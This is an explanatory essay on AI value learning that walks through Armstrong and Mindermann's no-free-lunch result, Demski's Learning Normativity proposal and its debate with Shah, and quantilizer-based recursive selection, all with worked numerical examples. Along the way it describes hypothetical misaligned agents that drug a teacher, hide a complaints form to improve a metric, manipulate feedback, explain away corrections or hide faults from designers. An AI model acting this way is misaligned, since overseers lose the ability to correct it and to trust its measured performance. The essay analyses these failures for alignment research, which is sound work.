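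In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) question whether people always have a settled preference to discover. They cite evidence that people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how AI systems affect people's preferences as they develop, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection. This approach fits Bob better than a fixed target does, but it requires a standard for good changes of mind, and an agent might influence people's reflection too.

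### Values or mistakes?

An agent may have no influence over what it learns and still learn the wrong thing. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, his summary of the 2020 paper, Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It meets two guards, one honest and one a liar. If it asks a guard at random and adopts the answer as its goal, its learning is uninfluenceable, even though the guard may have lied. A reader of the summary objected that a process could also settle, with certainty, on the reward function "make the teacher smile". The agent couldn't influence the choice of this goal, but it would have a strong incentive to drug the teacher.

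This objection is correct, and it shows how much depends on the rule P(R | μ), which links facts about the world to values. The natural source for such a rule is human behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour does not determine it. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the person's wants into actions and includes all their biases and mistakes. Someone who watches a customer buy white bread every day sees only the purchases, not the reward function or planner behind them.

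| What the customer wants | How the customer plans |
|---|---|
| White bread | Chooses what they want most |
| Anything but white bread | Chooses what they want least |
| Nothing in particular | Buys white bread whatever they want |

All three explanations predict the same purchases. More generally, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the customer in other shops doesn't help, because the same three explanations fit those purchases too. Asking the customer doesn't help either, because the answer is more behaviour to explain.

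Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, after similar theorems about learning without assumptions. The wrong explanations can lead to actions that are far from right. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one for a given reward function. Whatever policy the agent follows, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with the behaviour.

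Occam's razor, the usual way around such results, favours the wrong answers here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and those in the table contain almost nothing more. A realistic account of a person must contain much more, such as why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity also can't be used to tell a person's values from their exact opposite, because reversing both the wants and the planner takes only a few extra symbols. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language and relies on the plausible conjecture that realistic accounts are complex.

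People nevertheless infer what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong therefore argues that an agent can still learn values if its designers give it the right prior information. Researchers have since suggested several sources for this information.

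- *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes recording how people behave in tasks where the rewards are known, and learning from these how to get from behaviour to rewards.
- *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of professional tennis players that assumed they wanted to win the game, and so could infer their beliefs about their own serves.
- *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that many values serve other values, so an agent can infer some from the rest. It could work out that people oppose a catastrophe nobody has ever mentioned.
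- Hatgis-Kessell and Knox (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed the people instead of the assumption. By training them, rewording the question or showing them extra information, they got people to express preferences in ways that better fitted a learning algorithm's model.

Each of these needs a starting point that behaviour alone can't supply, such as a task with a known reward or a few values that somebody has already identified correctly. Hatgis-Kessell and Knox's experiments also show how easily the wording of a question changes the answer. The researchers aimed not to change people's underlying wants, but an agent that chose its own questions could use the same methods to get the answers it preferred.

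Demski objects in *Learning Normativity* (2020) that Armstrong's reply moves the problem up a level. Designers who can't write down human values may let an agent learn them, but they must then specify how it should learn. If they can't write down the right prior for that learning, they may let the agent learn the prior from people, but they must then specify how it should learn priors, and so on.

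This doesn't make prior information useless. Demski accepts that each step up gains something, and he describes his work as groundwork for Armstrong's programme. But wherever the designers stop adding levels, the top level stays as they wrote it, including any mistakes. He proposes instead an agent that learns at all the levels at once.

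## Can an agent learn norms at every level, including how to learn?

Children do something like this when they learn to speak, and nearly all succeed despite imperfect guidance. A child hears a great deal of speech, some of it wrong, and has to work out which parts to copy. Adults correct the child, but they make mistakes too. Schools teach rules of grammar, usually to children who are already fluent, and the rules have exceptions that nobody has fully written down. Usage, teachers and rules are all evidence of what correct speech is, but none of them defines it, because people can find mistakes in all three.

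In *Learning Normativity*, Demski uses this example to explain what he wants a machine to learn. By normativity he means correct behaviour at every level, roughly what the word "should" refers to. He distinguishes learning norms from learning values because norms come out of complex negotiations between people and may not maximize any set of values. Learning norms also differs from imitation, since a child who copied everything would copy slips of the tongue. Speakers recognize correct usage better than they produce it, so they can often catch their own mistakes and improve without a teacher.

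Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objects that language has no single correct usage to aim at. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and creative writing isn't an advanced form of grammar. A machine could outdo people at many writing tasks without getting closer to any one ideal. This objection seems right about language, but it mostly gives the agent more to learn, since the agent must also find out which norm applies where. Another reader suggested that rules fail mainly because usage keeps changing. Demski replied that the difficulty would remain even if English stopped changing today, and that people's opinions about how a language should adapt are part of what there is to learn.

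### No final authority

Demski lists nine criteria for an agent of this kind. Several follow from the assumption that any single piece of feedback may be wrong, so the agent must be able to treat feedback as strong evidence but not as certain. Jeffrey's rule partly allows this, since a shop manager who thinks yesterday's order was bad can give that a probability of, say, 0.8. But the manager has to pick the right number, taking into account everything the agent already knows.

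Demski considers virtual evidence an improvement, because the manager supplies only the strength of the evidence. Suppose the manager is four times as likely to complain after a bad order as after a good one. After a complaint, an agent that thought the chance of a bad order was 0.5 raises it to 0.8, while one that had good reason to think it was 0.1 raises it only to about 0.31.

Demski takes the same attitude to loss functions, the formulas that score how badly a learner is doing. He doesn't expect anyone to write one that an agent could safely optimize without reservation, whether it scores actions, ways of learning or ways of learning to learn. But people can offer a rough loss function and some useful feedback at each level, so the agent benefits from learning at every level. Nobody can teach infinitely many levels separately, so what the agent learns at one has to carry over to others.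 Occam's razor is a good starting rule at almost every level, as is suspicion of plans that work by manipulating people.

A companion essay from the same month, part of Demski's sequence *Pointing at Normativity*, gives the philosophical argument. What an agent should do depends on its goals and beliefs. If the agent is unsure of its goals, what it should do also depends on its beliefs about them and on the right way to turn all this into a decision, which it may be unsure of too. Whenever someone declares the list of factors complete, it is still reasonable to ask how to combine them. Demski describes this as a regress of uncertainty more than of justification.

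Demski applies this to proposed definitions of human values, such as what people say they want, what they choose, or what they would conclude after thinking for a very long time. Each has known faults; for instance, people who thought for that long might go mad. He would give the agent all these definitions, along with people's criticisms of them and comments on how the agent handles those criticisms. People could stop teaching once the agent's uncertainty about human values closely matched their own.

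Demski wants a level of learning that already oversees itself and so gains nothing from another overseer. This is his answer to the worry that whatever learns at all the finite levels is itself one more level above them. He explains the idea by comparing two kinds of infinite number. Ordinals describe positions in a sequence. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after every whole number, but ω + 1 comes after ω. Cardinals describe sizes, and adding one item to an infinite collection doesn't make it larger, so ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀. Demski wants a level that is like ℵ₀ in this respect. The analogy describes the goal but doesn't show that anyone can build such a level.

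### Feedback that can change its meaning

An agent that treats feedback as uncertain may still misunderstand it. When people call something weird, they often mean that it is unusual, but sometimes that it is bad. When they say they don't understand a plan, they may mean that they don't approve of it. Demski wants the agent to learn what people mean, and also when their feedback is less reliable. For example, a particular person's feedback might get worse just before lunch. Feedback should also keep its meaning through an ontology shift, a change in the agent's basic concepts. If the agent stops dividing produce into fruit and vegetables, it should still be able to use feedback given in those terms.

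An agent that can reinterpret any feedback can also explain away any correction, a danger Demski (2020) discusses in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. He therefore adds a requirement he calls robust listening, meaning that people must always be able to correct an agent that has gone off course. He admits that this is in tension with the requirement that the agent be able to reinterpret any feedback.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the work for his *Alignment Newsletter*, turned this into a dilemma. If the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can leave the agent misinterpreting all later feedback. If the order doesn't matter, it is hard to see how the agent could use early feedback to interpret later feedback better.

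Demski's answer is to keep all feedback in one pool and restart training whenever people add to it. In the first pass, the agent reads everything literally. The resulting agent then rereads the whole pool with more understanding, and the process repeats. Shah still suspected that the first pass could lock in a bad reading, and they left the point unresolved.

Restarting removes the advantage of early feedback, but a literal reading of feedback can be misleading whatever order it came in. Demski accepts that constant restarts would also be impractical. He thinks that without them, a half-trained agent could easily start ignoring feedback on the important matters where it is sure people are mistaken.

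### Feedback about reasoning

Sometimes people can see that an agent is reasoning badly even though they can't fault its answers. Suppose the stock agent measures customers' wishes by their complaints and makes the complaints form hard to find. Complaints fall, so by that measure the shops are doing better. The designers can object only to how the agent got the result. Demski calls such an objection process-level feedback.

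He thinks nothing else can deal with certain errors. Suppose an agent learns from rewards that people send by pressing a button. The hypothesis that rewards come from the button is true, so it will predict them at least as well as any hypothesis about what people value, and further rewards can't count against it. Similarly, the hypothesis that people's values are whatever their feedback indicates fits all feedback, including feedback the agent got by manipulation. To steer the agent away from these hypotheses, people have to criticize the hypotheses themselves.

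Probability theory allows this, but the agent learns very little from it. Demski's example is Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every program that might be generating the observations and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs may be malign, meaning that they have harmful aims of their own and predict well in order to gain influence. A program's opening part, or prefix, can define a new programming language for the rest, so a fault in the prefix is likely to affect every program that begins with it.

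Suppose only three programs remain. A and B share a prefix and have weights of 0.2 each, and C has a weight of 0.6. People find that A is malign and delete it. The agent then divides the remaining weights by 0.8 so that they add up to 1 again. This raises B's weight to 0.25, although the discovery about A should have cast doubt on B.

The agent would do better with an explicit belief about the prefix. Say it begins with a 10 per cent chance that the prefix is corrupt, in which case every program that uses it is malign. If the prefix is sound, each program has a 1 per cent chance of being malign anyway. After the discovery about A, the chance that the prefix is corrupt is

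0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92.

B is now about 92 per cent likely to be malign. If the agent multiplies B's weight by the remaining 8 per cent, and has no doubts about C, it gets the last column below.

| Program | Weight at first | After people delete A | If the agent also learns about the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B (same prefix as A) | 0.2 | 0.25 | about 0.03 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.75 | about 0.97 |

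This generalization matters because people can't find and delete every malign program themselves. But the agent generalized using a rule about corrupt prefixes, which contains two numbers that somebody chose. That rule is outside the three programs, so feedback about the programs can't correct it.

### One level that judges itself

A designer could also let the agent learn the rule by adding a second set of programs that learn from people's examples to recognize malign ones. Demski objects that programs in the second set are just as likely to be malign, and people don't yet have a way to give feedback on them. A third set would have the same problem, so he wants a single level that accepts feedback about all of its own computation, including the part that handles feedback.

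One commenter thought a few people could probably work out how to build this in a few years. The system would keep a log of its thoughts, and one component would read the log, judge it and modify the system, occasionally including itself. The commenter recognized that the component might remove its own ability to make good edits, but did not expect this problem to be insurmountable.

Demski is less optimistic. He expects the problem to remain hard even if designers could see everything that happens inside the system. A system that judges itself can interpret criticism in its own favour. He hopes for a basin of attraction, a range of starting points from which repeated self-correction leads to the same good result, but the system would have to start within that range. Jérémy similarly says that the outcome would depend heavily on the system's initial prior, and adds that different self-examining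 processes may reach different conclusions about norms. Such a process can end badly, as it did for Lewis's reasoner, which kept switching to the method it estimated to be best.

*Learning Normativity* also lists two practical obstacles. People can label only reasoning that they understand, so the agent would have to extend their judgements from simple cases to ones no person can follow. The agent may also need to run a malign program to evaluate it, and giving the program a low weight is no protection if running it is enough to cause harm.

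### What would constrain such an agent?

A commenter called Bunthut doubted that the project was coherent. If Demski's agent works within a formal system, Bunthut argued, it has assumptions it can't revise. If it can revise anything, no principle of rationality constrains it, and its only limits are physical.

Demski replied that a programmable computer, unlike an arbitrary lump of matter, has a rigid structure that its programs can't change, but that this structure assumes very little about what the programs will do. Solomonoff induction assumes much more. It can learn a huge variety of programs, but it can't learn that Bayes' rule is the wrong way to choose between them. Demski wants something in between, a fixed underlying learning system that can learn any way of selecting hypotheses.

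Bunthut largely accepted this, noting that a person's neurons likewise keep learning in their own way, whether or not the person thinks that way is valid. But Bunthut thought an agent should eventually be able to consider running on different hardware, since nobody fully trusts the hardware they have.

Bunthut also raised a harder version of the objection. Many children believe for a time that the words of their own language are the real names of things. People who outgrow this belief find it hard to explain what they once believed. Demski suggested that such a belief gets its meaning from the inferences around it, for instance that one can learn a thing's real name by asking a parent, and that people who use other names are mistaken.

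Bunthut replied that a confused belief has no consistent set of inferences around it. In a logical inductor, a false belief still means something definite, because the system uses its beliefs in a fixed way. Demski's agent would simultaneously revise its beliefs and how it uses them, so it is unclear what would make any of those beliefs true or false.

Demski's comparison answers the first version, because an agent can have fixed machinery and still be free to revise every opinion it holds. But a computer runs a malign program just as well as a good one, so the machinery doesn't protect against bad norms. Protection has to come from the agent's starting state and the feedback it gets.

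### Is it necessary to go this far?

Shah was not convinced that an agent needs to learn at every level. He pointed out that when people think about reasoning in the abstract, they often miss things that would be obvious in a concrete case. He thought a fixed way of reading feedback could be good enough even if it was slightly wrong, as long as it allowed for error. His example was Boltzmann rationality, a common model in which people choose better options more often, but not always. For two options A and B with utilities u(A) and u(B), a simple version is

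P(A) / P(B) = e^(u(A) − u(B)).

If 70 per cent of customers buy a large loaf and 30 per cent a small one, the model assigns the large loaf a value that is higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. But most of those who buy the large loaf might throw half of it away and regret buying it. Demski objected that this model has to treat the most common choice as the best, so it fails wherever mistakes are more common than good choices. Shah agreed, and said that designers should update the model as their systems become more capable.

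This was their main disagreement. Shah does not think anyone needs a method that works for systems of unlimited ability. He wants designers to be able to notice when a method stops working, fix it and continue. To do this, they must rule out systems that hide their faults until it is too late to fix them. One way is to let a system choose its own actions only in situations on an approved list, make it follow a safe default everywhere else, and lengthen the list over time. The stock agent might choose its own orders on normal trading days and repeat last year's orders during a flood. If the method fails to keep up with the system's abilities, the agent becomes unhelpful rather than dangerous.

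Shah also distinguished the training method from the agent it produces. Designers could train a language model with the Boltzmann formula and still get one that interprets instructions sensibly. The agent might need to reason well at every level, but he saw no reason the training method had to represent those levels.

Demski replied that his approach must be able to handle feedback at any level, but doesn't require people to give it at every level. Shah asked what use that ability would be if people never gave feedback at every level, and whether Demski would be satisfied with five levels if people turned out to be unable to give feedback at level six or above.

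Demski said this would depend on the reason. If people simply ran out of working memory, the agent should try to work out what feedback they would give with more of it. It would have to be careful, because the simplest extrapolation is that people want it to copy their confusion. He added that much feedback applies to all levels at once, such as advice about probability or warnings against manipulation. He compared the criterion to Bayes' rule, which can be used to update on any proposition although people observe only a narrow range of them.

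Demski thought that fixing methods step by step would eventually lead to his approach, because designers who keep adding one more level for the system to learn would at some point want to automate the process.

He also doubted that they would always know how capable a system was. GPT-3, a large language model of the time, could imitate many kinds of people, so it probably contained more knowledge than its imitation of any one of them revealed. Checks suited to a system five times as capable as a person might therefore be used on a much more capable one. Shah answered that he expected good checks to keep working as computing power grew by several orders of magnitude.

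Demski conceded that his scheme might not address the most important obstacles, and that it could end up as one of many tools in a series like Shah's. Shah's concession was to prefer a later statement of the goal, which was to do as well as the limits of human reasoning allow.

Shah's plan seems the more practical of the two as long as failures are visible. But it needs some way to decide whether today is a normal trading day, and Shah would train a classifier for this and test it thoroughly. Safety would then depend on a classifier with nothing above it to correct its mistakes, which is the situation Demski wants to avoid. Demski's own solution requires the self-judging level, for which he had no working design.

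### Feedback as a bet

Demski later recast these ideas in terms of the traders and prices of logical induction. In 2024 he proposed that people should be able to add any trader to the market, which he called complete feedback. A trader can calculate what another trader will do and make the opposite trades, so people can add one to oppose a way of reasoning as well as a conclusion. They can't do this with an agent that learns only from rewards and observations.

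Demski considers complete feedback necessary for safety, because without it there are malign hypotheses that no feedback can rule out. He doesn't consider it sufficient, because people must still identify those hypotheses and teach the agent which feedback is legitimate, so that it doesn't trust feedback it could get by manipulating people.

A commenter objected that evidence constantly pushes a system's beliefs towards accuracy, so the system may find a way around any traders that people add to push the other way. Demski replied that accuracy doesn't always determine which prediction to make, because a prediction can influence the events it is about. If the stock agent places whatever order it predicts, a prediction of a large order would come true, but so would a prediction of a small one. The commenter had no objection to feedback that only chooses between such predictions, which leaves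 feedback that contradicts the evidence as the harder case.

In 2025 Demski went further and treated predictions and evidence as the same kind of thing, which he calls judgements. The theorem prover in a logical inductor is then a trader with unlimited money that buys every proved sentence at the full price of $1. Unlimited money is safe here because the theorem prover never reverses a judgement. Another trader might favour simple sentences and buy them whenever they cost less than 5 cents. A philosophical intuition is like a trader with limited money, which moves the price but loses influence if later judgements go against it. The stock agent could treat the manager's complaint the same way. This captures much of what Demski meant in 2020 by feedback that is informative but never final.

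A reader of this later work objected that in philosophy, the market's conclusions rest only on the intuitions it started with. The prover eventually settles many of the bets about mathematics, but there is no such prover for norms. Two agents that begin with different intuitions may therefore never agree, even about questions that seem to have one right answer, such as which decision theory is correct.

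## Can repeated selection by an agent's own standards arrive at good norms?

In late 2020, Demski tried twice to design a level of learning that evaluates itself. In both models, a population of candidate systems repeatedly selects its own replacements, using the standards of its current members. He hoped that selection would eventually stop changing anything, and that the standards left at that point would be good. Both models are built from quantilizers, a type of agent that Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed in 2015 as a safer alternative to a maximiser.

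### Optimizing only a little

A maximiser takes whichever action scores highest, so if its utility function contains a mistake, it tends to find the action that exploits the mistake. A quantilizer ranks actions the same way but picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a distribution that its designers believe to be safe. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, suggests using the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. For the stock agent, these could be the orders that human managers place. With q = 1/10, the agent draws an order at random from the best-scoring tenth of them. With q = 1, it copies the managers, and as q approaches 0, its choice approaches the best-scoring order that a manager might place.

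The safety argument is short. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the safe distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the total probability and scales it up by 1/q, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

If c is the total probability of catastrophic actions in the safe distribution, adding this up over those actions gives

risk of catastrophe ≤ c/q.

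Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely orders and one of them would bankrupt the shops, so c is 1/1,000. The best-scoring tenth contains 100 orders. If the agent's faulty utility function puts the ruinous order among them, the risk is 1/100, which is c/q. Otherwise, the risk is zero. The designers need to know only roughly how rare ruinous orders are, not which ones they are.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee has a higher expected utility. The guarantee has to hold whichever actions turn out to be harmful, so no action can have a probability above D(a)/q. An agent does best within that limit by giving the top-scoring actions the full D(a)/q and the rest zero.

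Quantilizing also limits the risk that an agent will build a maximiser as its successor. An agent that settles for any good enough result might build one, because a maximiser would achieve such a result. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to do this as the people it learned from, who would hardly ever do it.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) worked out when the guarantee applies. He splits the designers' real goal into the part they wrote down and the part they left out, and assumes that the demonstrations handle the missing part reasonably well on average. If there is a limit to how much better an action can be than its written score, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If there is only a limit to how much worse it can be, either copying the demonstrations or maximizing the written score gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.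 If there is no limit either way, only copying has any guarantee.

Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but its score measured how far it leaned forward. A maximiser leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximisers on the real goal in all three games. They clearly beat plain copying of the demonstrations only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than copying in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

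These quantilizers were approximations because they were based on only a sample of human play. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a researcher who had proposed a different kind of cautious AI said that how to train a real quantilizer was an open problem.

MIRI also warned that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and Demski's models use them repeatedly. If the stock agent quantilizes separately on Monday and Tuesday with q = 1/10, a particular pair of orders can be up to 100 times as likely as it was under the managers. This matters if the combination causes the harm, for example if two large orders in a row overflow the cold store. The agent could keep the factor at 10 by quantilizing over two-day plans, but it would then have to plan both days at once.

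### A population that selects its own members

A quantilizer needs a value function to rank the options, a safe distribution to draw them from, and a number q. The designers could get any of these wrong, so Demski wants the agent to learn them all. But the search for good ones could exploit mistakes in its own scoring, so he would use a quantilizer for the search too. That quantilizer needs its own value function, distribution and q, so the regress of levels returns.

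*Learning Normativity* collapses these levels by giving every object in the population the same form. Each object has an output (such as an order for the shops), a value function for scoring other objects, a safe distribution over objects, and a value of q. In practice, an object would be a short program that can produce any of these.

1. Draw three objects at random from the current population.
2. Take the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and q from the third.
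3. Rank the objects in that safe distribution by that value function, and pick one at random from the best fraction q.

Repeating this many times produces the next population, which then selects another. The process ends at a stationary distribution, where the mix of objects stays the same from one round to the next. The term comes from the theory of Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the present one. If a tenth of one shop's customers switch to a rival each week and a tenth of the rival's customers switch back, the two shops end up with equal shares, and further switching doesn't change them. In Demski's process, each new object depends on three earlier ones, so its history is a branching tree instead of a chain. Once the mix is stationary, another level of learning adds nothing, which is the property he wanted. The user then draws an object and uses its output.

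A population can be stationary and still be terrible. If it consists entirely of copies of one object, and that object's safe distribution contains only itself, every round has to select it again, however bad its output is. Demski expects many "crazy" fixed points, so people need some way to steer the process towards a good one.

He steers the process by choosing its starting population. Any stationary distribution can be reached this way, because a process that starts in one stays there. The agent is unsure which starting population is right, so it spreads its belief over many of them. It can't reduce this to a belief about which single object to start from, because a mixed population can behave differently from the pure populations that make it up. Suppose each object is labelled 0 or 1, and a new object gets a 1 if its two randomly chosen parents differ, and a 0 otherwise. Populations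 of all 0s and all 1s both produce only 0s, but an even mixture of the two produces half 1s.

Feedback then changes the agent's belief about where to start. Suppose two starting populations, X and Y, are equally likely to be right. The process that begins with X produces a certain bad object 20 per cent of the time, and the one that begins with Y does so 5 per cent of the time. When people reject the object, the agent should lower its belief in X. Under one simple rule, it multiplies its belief in each population by the chance that the process does not produce the object, which is 0.8 for X and 0.95 for Y. After rescaling, X has a probability of about 0.46 and Y about 0.54.

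The model is attractive because many kinds of feedback can take this form. If a manager rejects an order, that counts against objects that output it. Records of what managers usually order count in favour of objects whose safe distributions fit them. People can say how a value function should score other objects' safe distributions, or other value functions. Value functions can also read other objects' code, so people can teach them to give suspicious code lower scores. Feedback against an object also counts against whatever would have selected it, so the agent generalizes from the feedback, which it did not do when people simply deleted a malign program.

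Repeated selection would take an enormous amount of computing, because the agent has to build a large tree of selections and run it many times to find out what a single starting population leads to. Some starting populations may never settle, in which case Demski would impose a cutoff.

### Where the model fails

Demski found two serious faults. One is that feedback has a fixed meaning. Someone has to decide in advance how a comment such as "that order is weird" changes the agent's beliefs about objects, and this rule never changes. Even if the population comes to include objects that correctly interpret what the manager meant, the agent will keep processing the comment in the original way.

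The other fault is that malign objects in the starting population could give high scores to objects that look innocent but contain subtle bugs. After a few rounds, the malign objects would be gone but the bugs would remain. Feedback against the malign objects would then achieve nothing, because the final population no longer contains them. People could also criticize the starting population directly, but its members weren't selected, so the agent can't trace the criticism to its selection habits and generalize from it.

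One possible solution is to consider only starting populations that are already stationary. Any malign object present at the start would then still be there at the end, when feedback could be applied to it. Demski calls this "annoyingly non-constructive" because it is unclear how to find such populations without running the selection process, including any malign code.

Jérémy thought the whole attempt was premature because researchers need a clearer idea of what learning and feedback are before they add layers of them. Demski included the model mainly because he feared that his list of criteria would otherwise look impossible to meet. The model shows that one formal system can accept feedback about many levels, but not yet that the system would use the feedback well.

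### Letting later rounds reinterpret feedback

*Recursive Quantilizers II*, published a few weeks later, replaces the objects with question-answering systems. The stock agent's owners could ask such a system how many crates to order, and could also ask it for a value function or a safe distribution over other systems.

People provide the value function and safe distribution for the first round. In every later round, two systems are drawn from the previous round's population. One supplies a value function and the other a safe distribution, which are used to quantilize again. Demski either keeps the quantilization parameter q fixed or has a third system supply it. Because the draws are independent, no system evaluates itself, and one system may catch another's mistakes, though this helps less if the whole population makes the same mistake.

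All the value functions use the same record of feedback. People write the first one, which counts only explicit ratings, while later ones are supposed to take comments and context into account. Suppose a manager rates an order as bad, but adds that it would have been fine if the lorry had arrived on time. The first value function gives lower scores to systems that would place such an order. A later one can attribute the bad rating to the late lorry.

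Demski hopes that this reconciles robust listening with reinterpretation. If people see a system do something stupid, they can add a rating that removes all such systems in the first round. They can also rate down systems that fail to penalize the stupid behaviour, systems that fail to penalize those systems, and so on. The final population therefore depends entirely on a literal reading of the feedback and also entirely on a more careful one.

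People can rate reasoning as well as answers. Demski imagines systems that get most of their general knowledge from a large collection of questions with human answers. They would also learn from code that people have marked as acceptable or bad, including toy programs written to illustrate bad reasoning, and from examples of single computational steps that went wrong. Because later rounds learn from the same data, criticism of the starting systems can generalize to later ones.

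### A person at every step, or only at the first

The new model resembles iterated amplification, a training method proposed by Paul Christiano. A person answers difficult questions and can pass smaller ones to an AI model. Developers then train a faster model to give the answers that the pair gave. The person works with the faster model on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The ideal behind this is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", an unlimited tree of people who can each pass sub-questions to others in the same position.

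Demski keeps the cycle but replaces the person with a quantilizer. Each round quantilizes, which is slow, and then trains a fast model to imitate the resulting population. The next round draws from that model. If this imitation were perfect, the process would reach the same equilibrium as the ideal version.

In iterated amplification, a person makes the final decisions at every stage. Demski thinks this may make the system safer but may also limit it, because its abilities depend on how well people break problems into parts. In his own model, people can point out faults in human reasoning, and the systems can then reason differently. If people think HCH is the best way to reason, the model should end up approximating HCH.

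Some readers asked whether this improved reasoning could be given as advice to the people in the HCH tree. Demski doubts it. To stay safe, those people have to follow restrictions, such as never running an unrestricted search through a huge set of hypotheses, and nobody has written down the full list. People also have to be able to understand every computation in the tree, so a safe HCH could not use concepts that no person has. A language model trained on vast amounts of text may use such concepts.

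Demski's own systems might also have to do without such concepts, if the safety ratings exclude any reasoning that nobody can check. He argues that this would happen only if no reasoning that people approve of could justify using them, even after many rounds of improvement, and that no other safe method could then use them. This is a strong claim, and it assumes that the later rounds really extend people's judgement. In iterated amplification, the person who takes part in each round can notice if they don't. In the ideal version of Demski's model, nobody checks again after the first round, though in practice he wants people to inspect the intermediate results.

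He also thinks that the amount of feedback has to grow with the number of rounds. With very little feedback, the systems have too little information to improve anything and produce nonsense. A moderate amount is more dangerous because it could produce systems that are very capable and malign. He hopes that with enough feedback, the process falls into a basin of attraction and ends well regardless of the details. It is hard to know in advance how much is enough.

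### How the risk builds up

By the end of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. His main worry was that the bound c/q covers only a single act of selection. If the systems selected in one round supply the safe distribution for the next, the best guarantee on c for the new round may be the old c/q. After n rounds, the bound would then be c/qⁿ. With c at one in a million, the bound grows as follows:

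| Rounds | Bound with q = 1/100 | Bound with q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 4 in a million |
| 3 | 1 (no bound at all) | 8 in a million |
| 20 | no bound | no bound |

After three rounds, the argument no longer rules out catastrophe, though it doesn't show that catastrophe is certain. Selecting less strictly delays the problem, but the guarantee still runs out in 20 rounds if the agent picks from the top half each time, and the process is supposed to continue until nothing changes. One reader compared the process to evolution, where each generation can differ only slightly from the last but not much limits where the species ends up.

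The bound could be too pessimistic. If the agent gets better at recognizing catastrophes with each round, it can avoid dangers in later rounds that it could only hedge against in earlier ones. For example, if the first round has a risk of 1 in 10,000 and each later round has half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2 in 10,000, however many rounds there are. Demski would like to prove something like this, but he doesn't see how to show that the improvement is large enough.

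### Drifting into other values

Some randomness is acceptable in a single quantilizer because most random choices from a safe distribution are merely mediocre. In the recursive models, a mediocre choice may be a value function that then selects other systems. Demski says that if either the value function or the safe distribution is poor enough, the system they select will be poor too.

Suppose 1 per cent of systems are bad, and a new system is bad whenever either of the two that selected it was. About 2 per cent are bad after one round, 4 per cent after two, 8 per cent after three and 72 per cent after seven. If a good system could always correct for a bad partner, a new system would be bad only when both of its selectors were, and the share would fall to 0.01 per cent after one round and one in 100 million after two. The process therefore has to start among systems that can correct each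 other's errors, and random choices must not take it out of that group.

Demski doubts that the safe distribution can ensure this. The first round has to find a system that fits people's feedback very well to get into the right basin, and such systems are rare, so q has to be tiny. But many other sets of values are just as coherent, and a population that adopted one of them would preserve it equally well. If systems with good values make up one in a million of the safe distribution and systems with some other stable set of values make up one in a thousand, c is far larger than q and the bound is useless. The designers would have to exclude nearly all the wrong values from the safe distribution beforehand, but how to tell which values are wrong is most of what they wanted the agent to learn.

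Demski sees other problems with his quantilizers. A quantilizer returns one moderately optimized system, so it is poorly suited to combining partial models with different strengths. The approach also focuses on selection and largely leaves out how beliefs should respond to evidence. And each round derives a new account of good reasoning from the previous round's principles, so nothing ensures that successive rounds are consistent. A bookmaker could profit from the disagreement between two rounds, as he did from the woman at the party. Logical inductors limit such losses, and Demski thinks his quantilizers miss radical probabilism's lesson about how beliefs can change soundly over time.

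### Starting close to a good system

In the comments on his post, Demski suggested two repairs. The first is to draw candidates from systems close to the current one instead of from all possible systems. The quantilizer then only has to improve a system that is already good, and the designers only have to assume that catastrophic changes are rare among these candidates.

The designers would need a good initial system of the same kind as those they hope to train, such as a large neural network, though the first value function and safe distribution would be easier to write as ordinary code. They would also have to define "nearby" so that it excludes a system with its values reversed. That suggests comparing systems by their answers rather than their internal numbers, but random systems that are close in this sense are much harder to draw. Even one changed answer could be disastrous. For example,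 a system might keep its present values but recommend a value function that favours reversing them in the next round. The designers could require the systems it would select to be similar as well, and the systems those would select, but each requirement makes candidates harder to find.

Demski's other repair requires every round to be an improvement. The process would stop if it couldn't safely rule out selecting the current system or an earlier one. He considers requiring progress in several respects at once, including answers to test questions, the safety of the system's reasoning, and the quality of its value function and safe distribution. He would particularly want the risk of catastrophe to fall each time, perhaps by half. Adding requirements makes the process more likely to stop early, possibly before the systems are very useful.

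The difficulty is that the existing systems do the measuring. Lewis's reasoner also improved at every step by its own estimate. Demski accepts that the initial system must already be good at estimating risk, and that a single bad estimate along the way could lead to catastrophe. His two repairs might keep a system that estimates risk well from getting worse at it, but they can't produce such a system.

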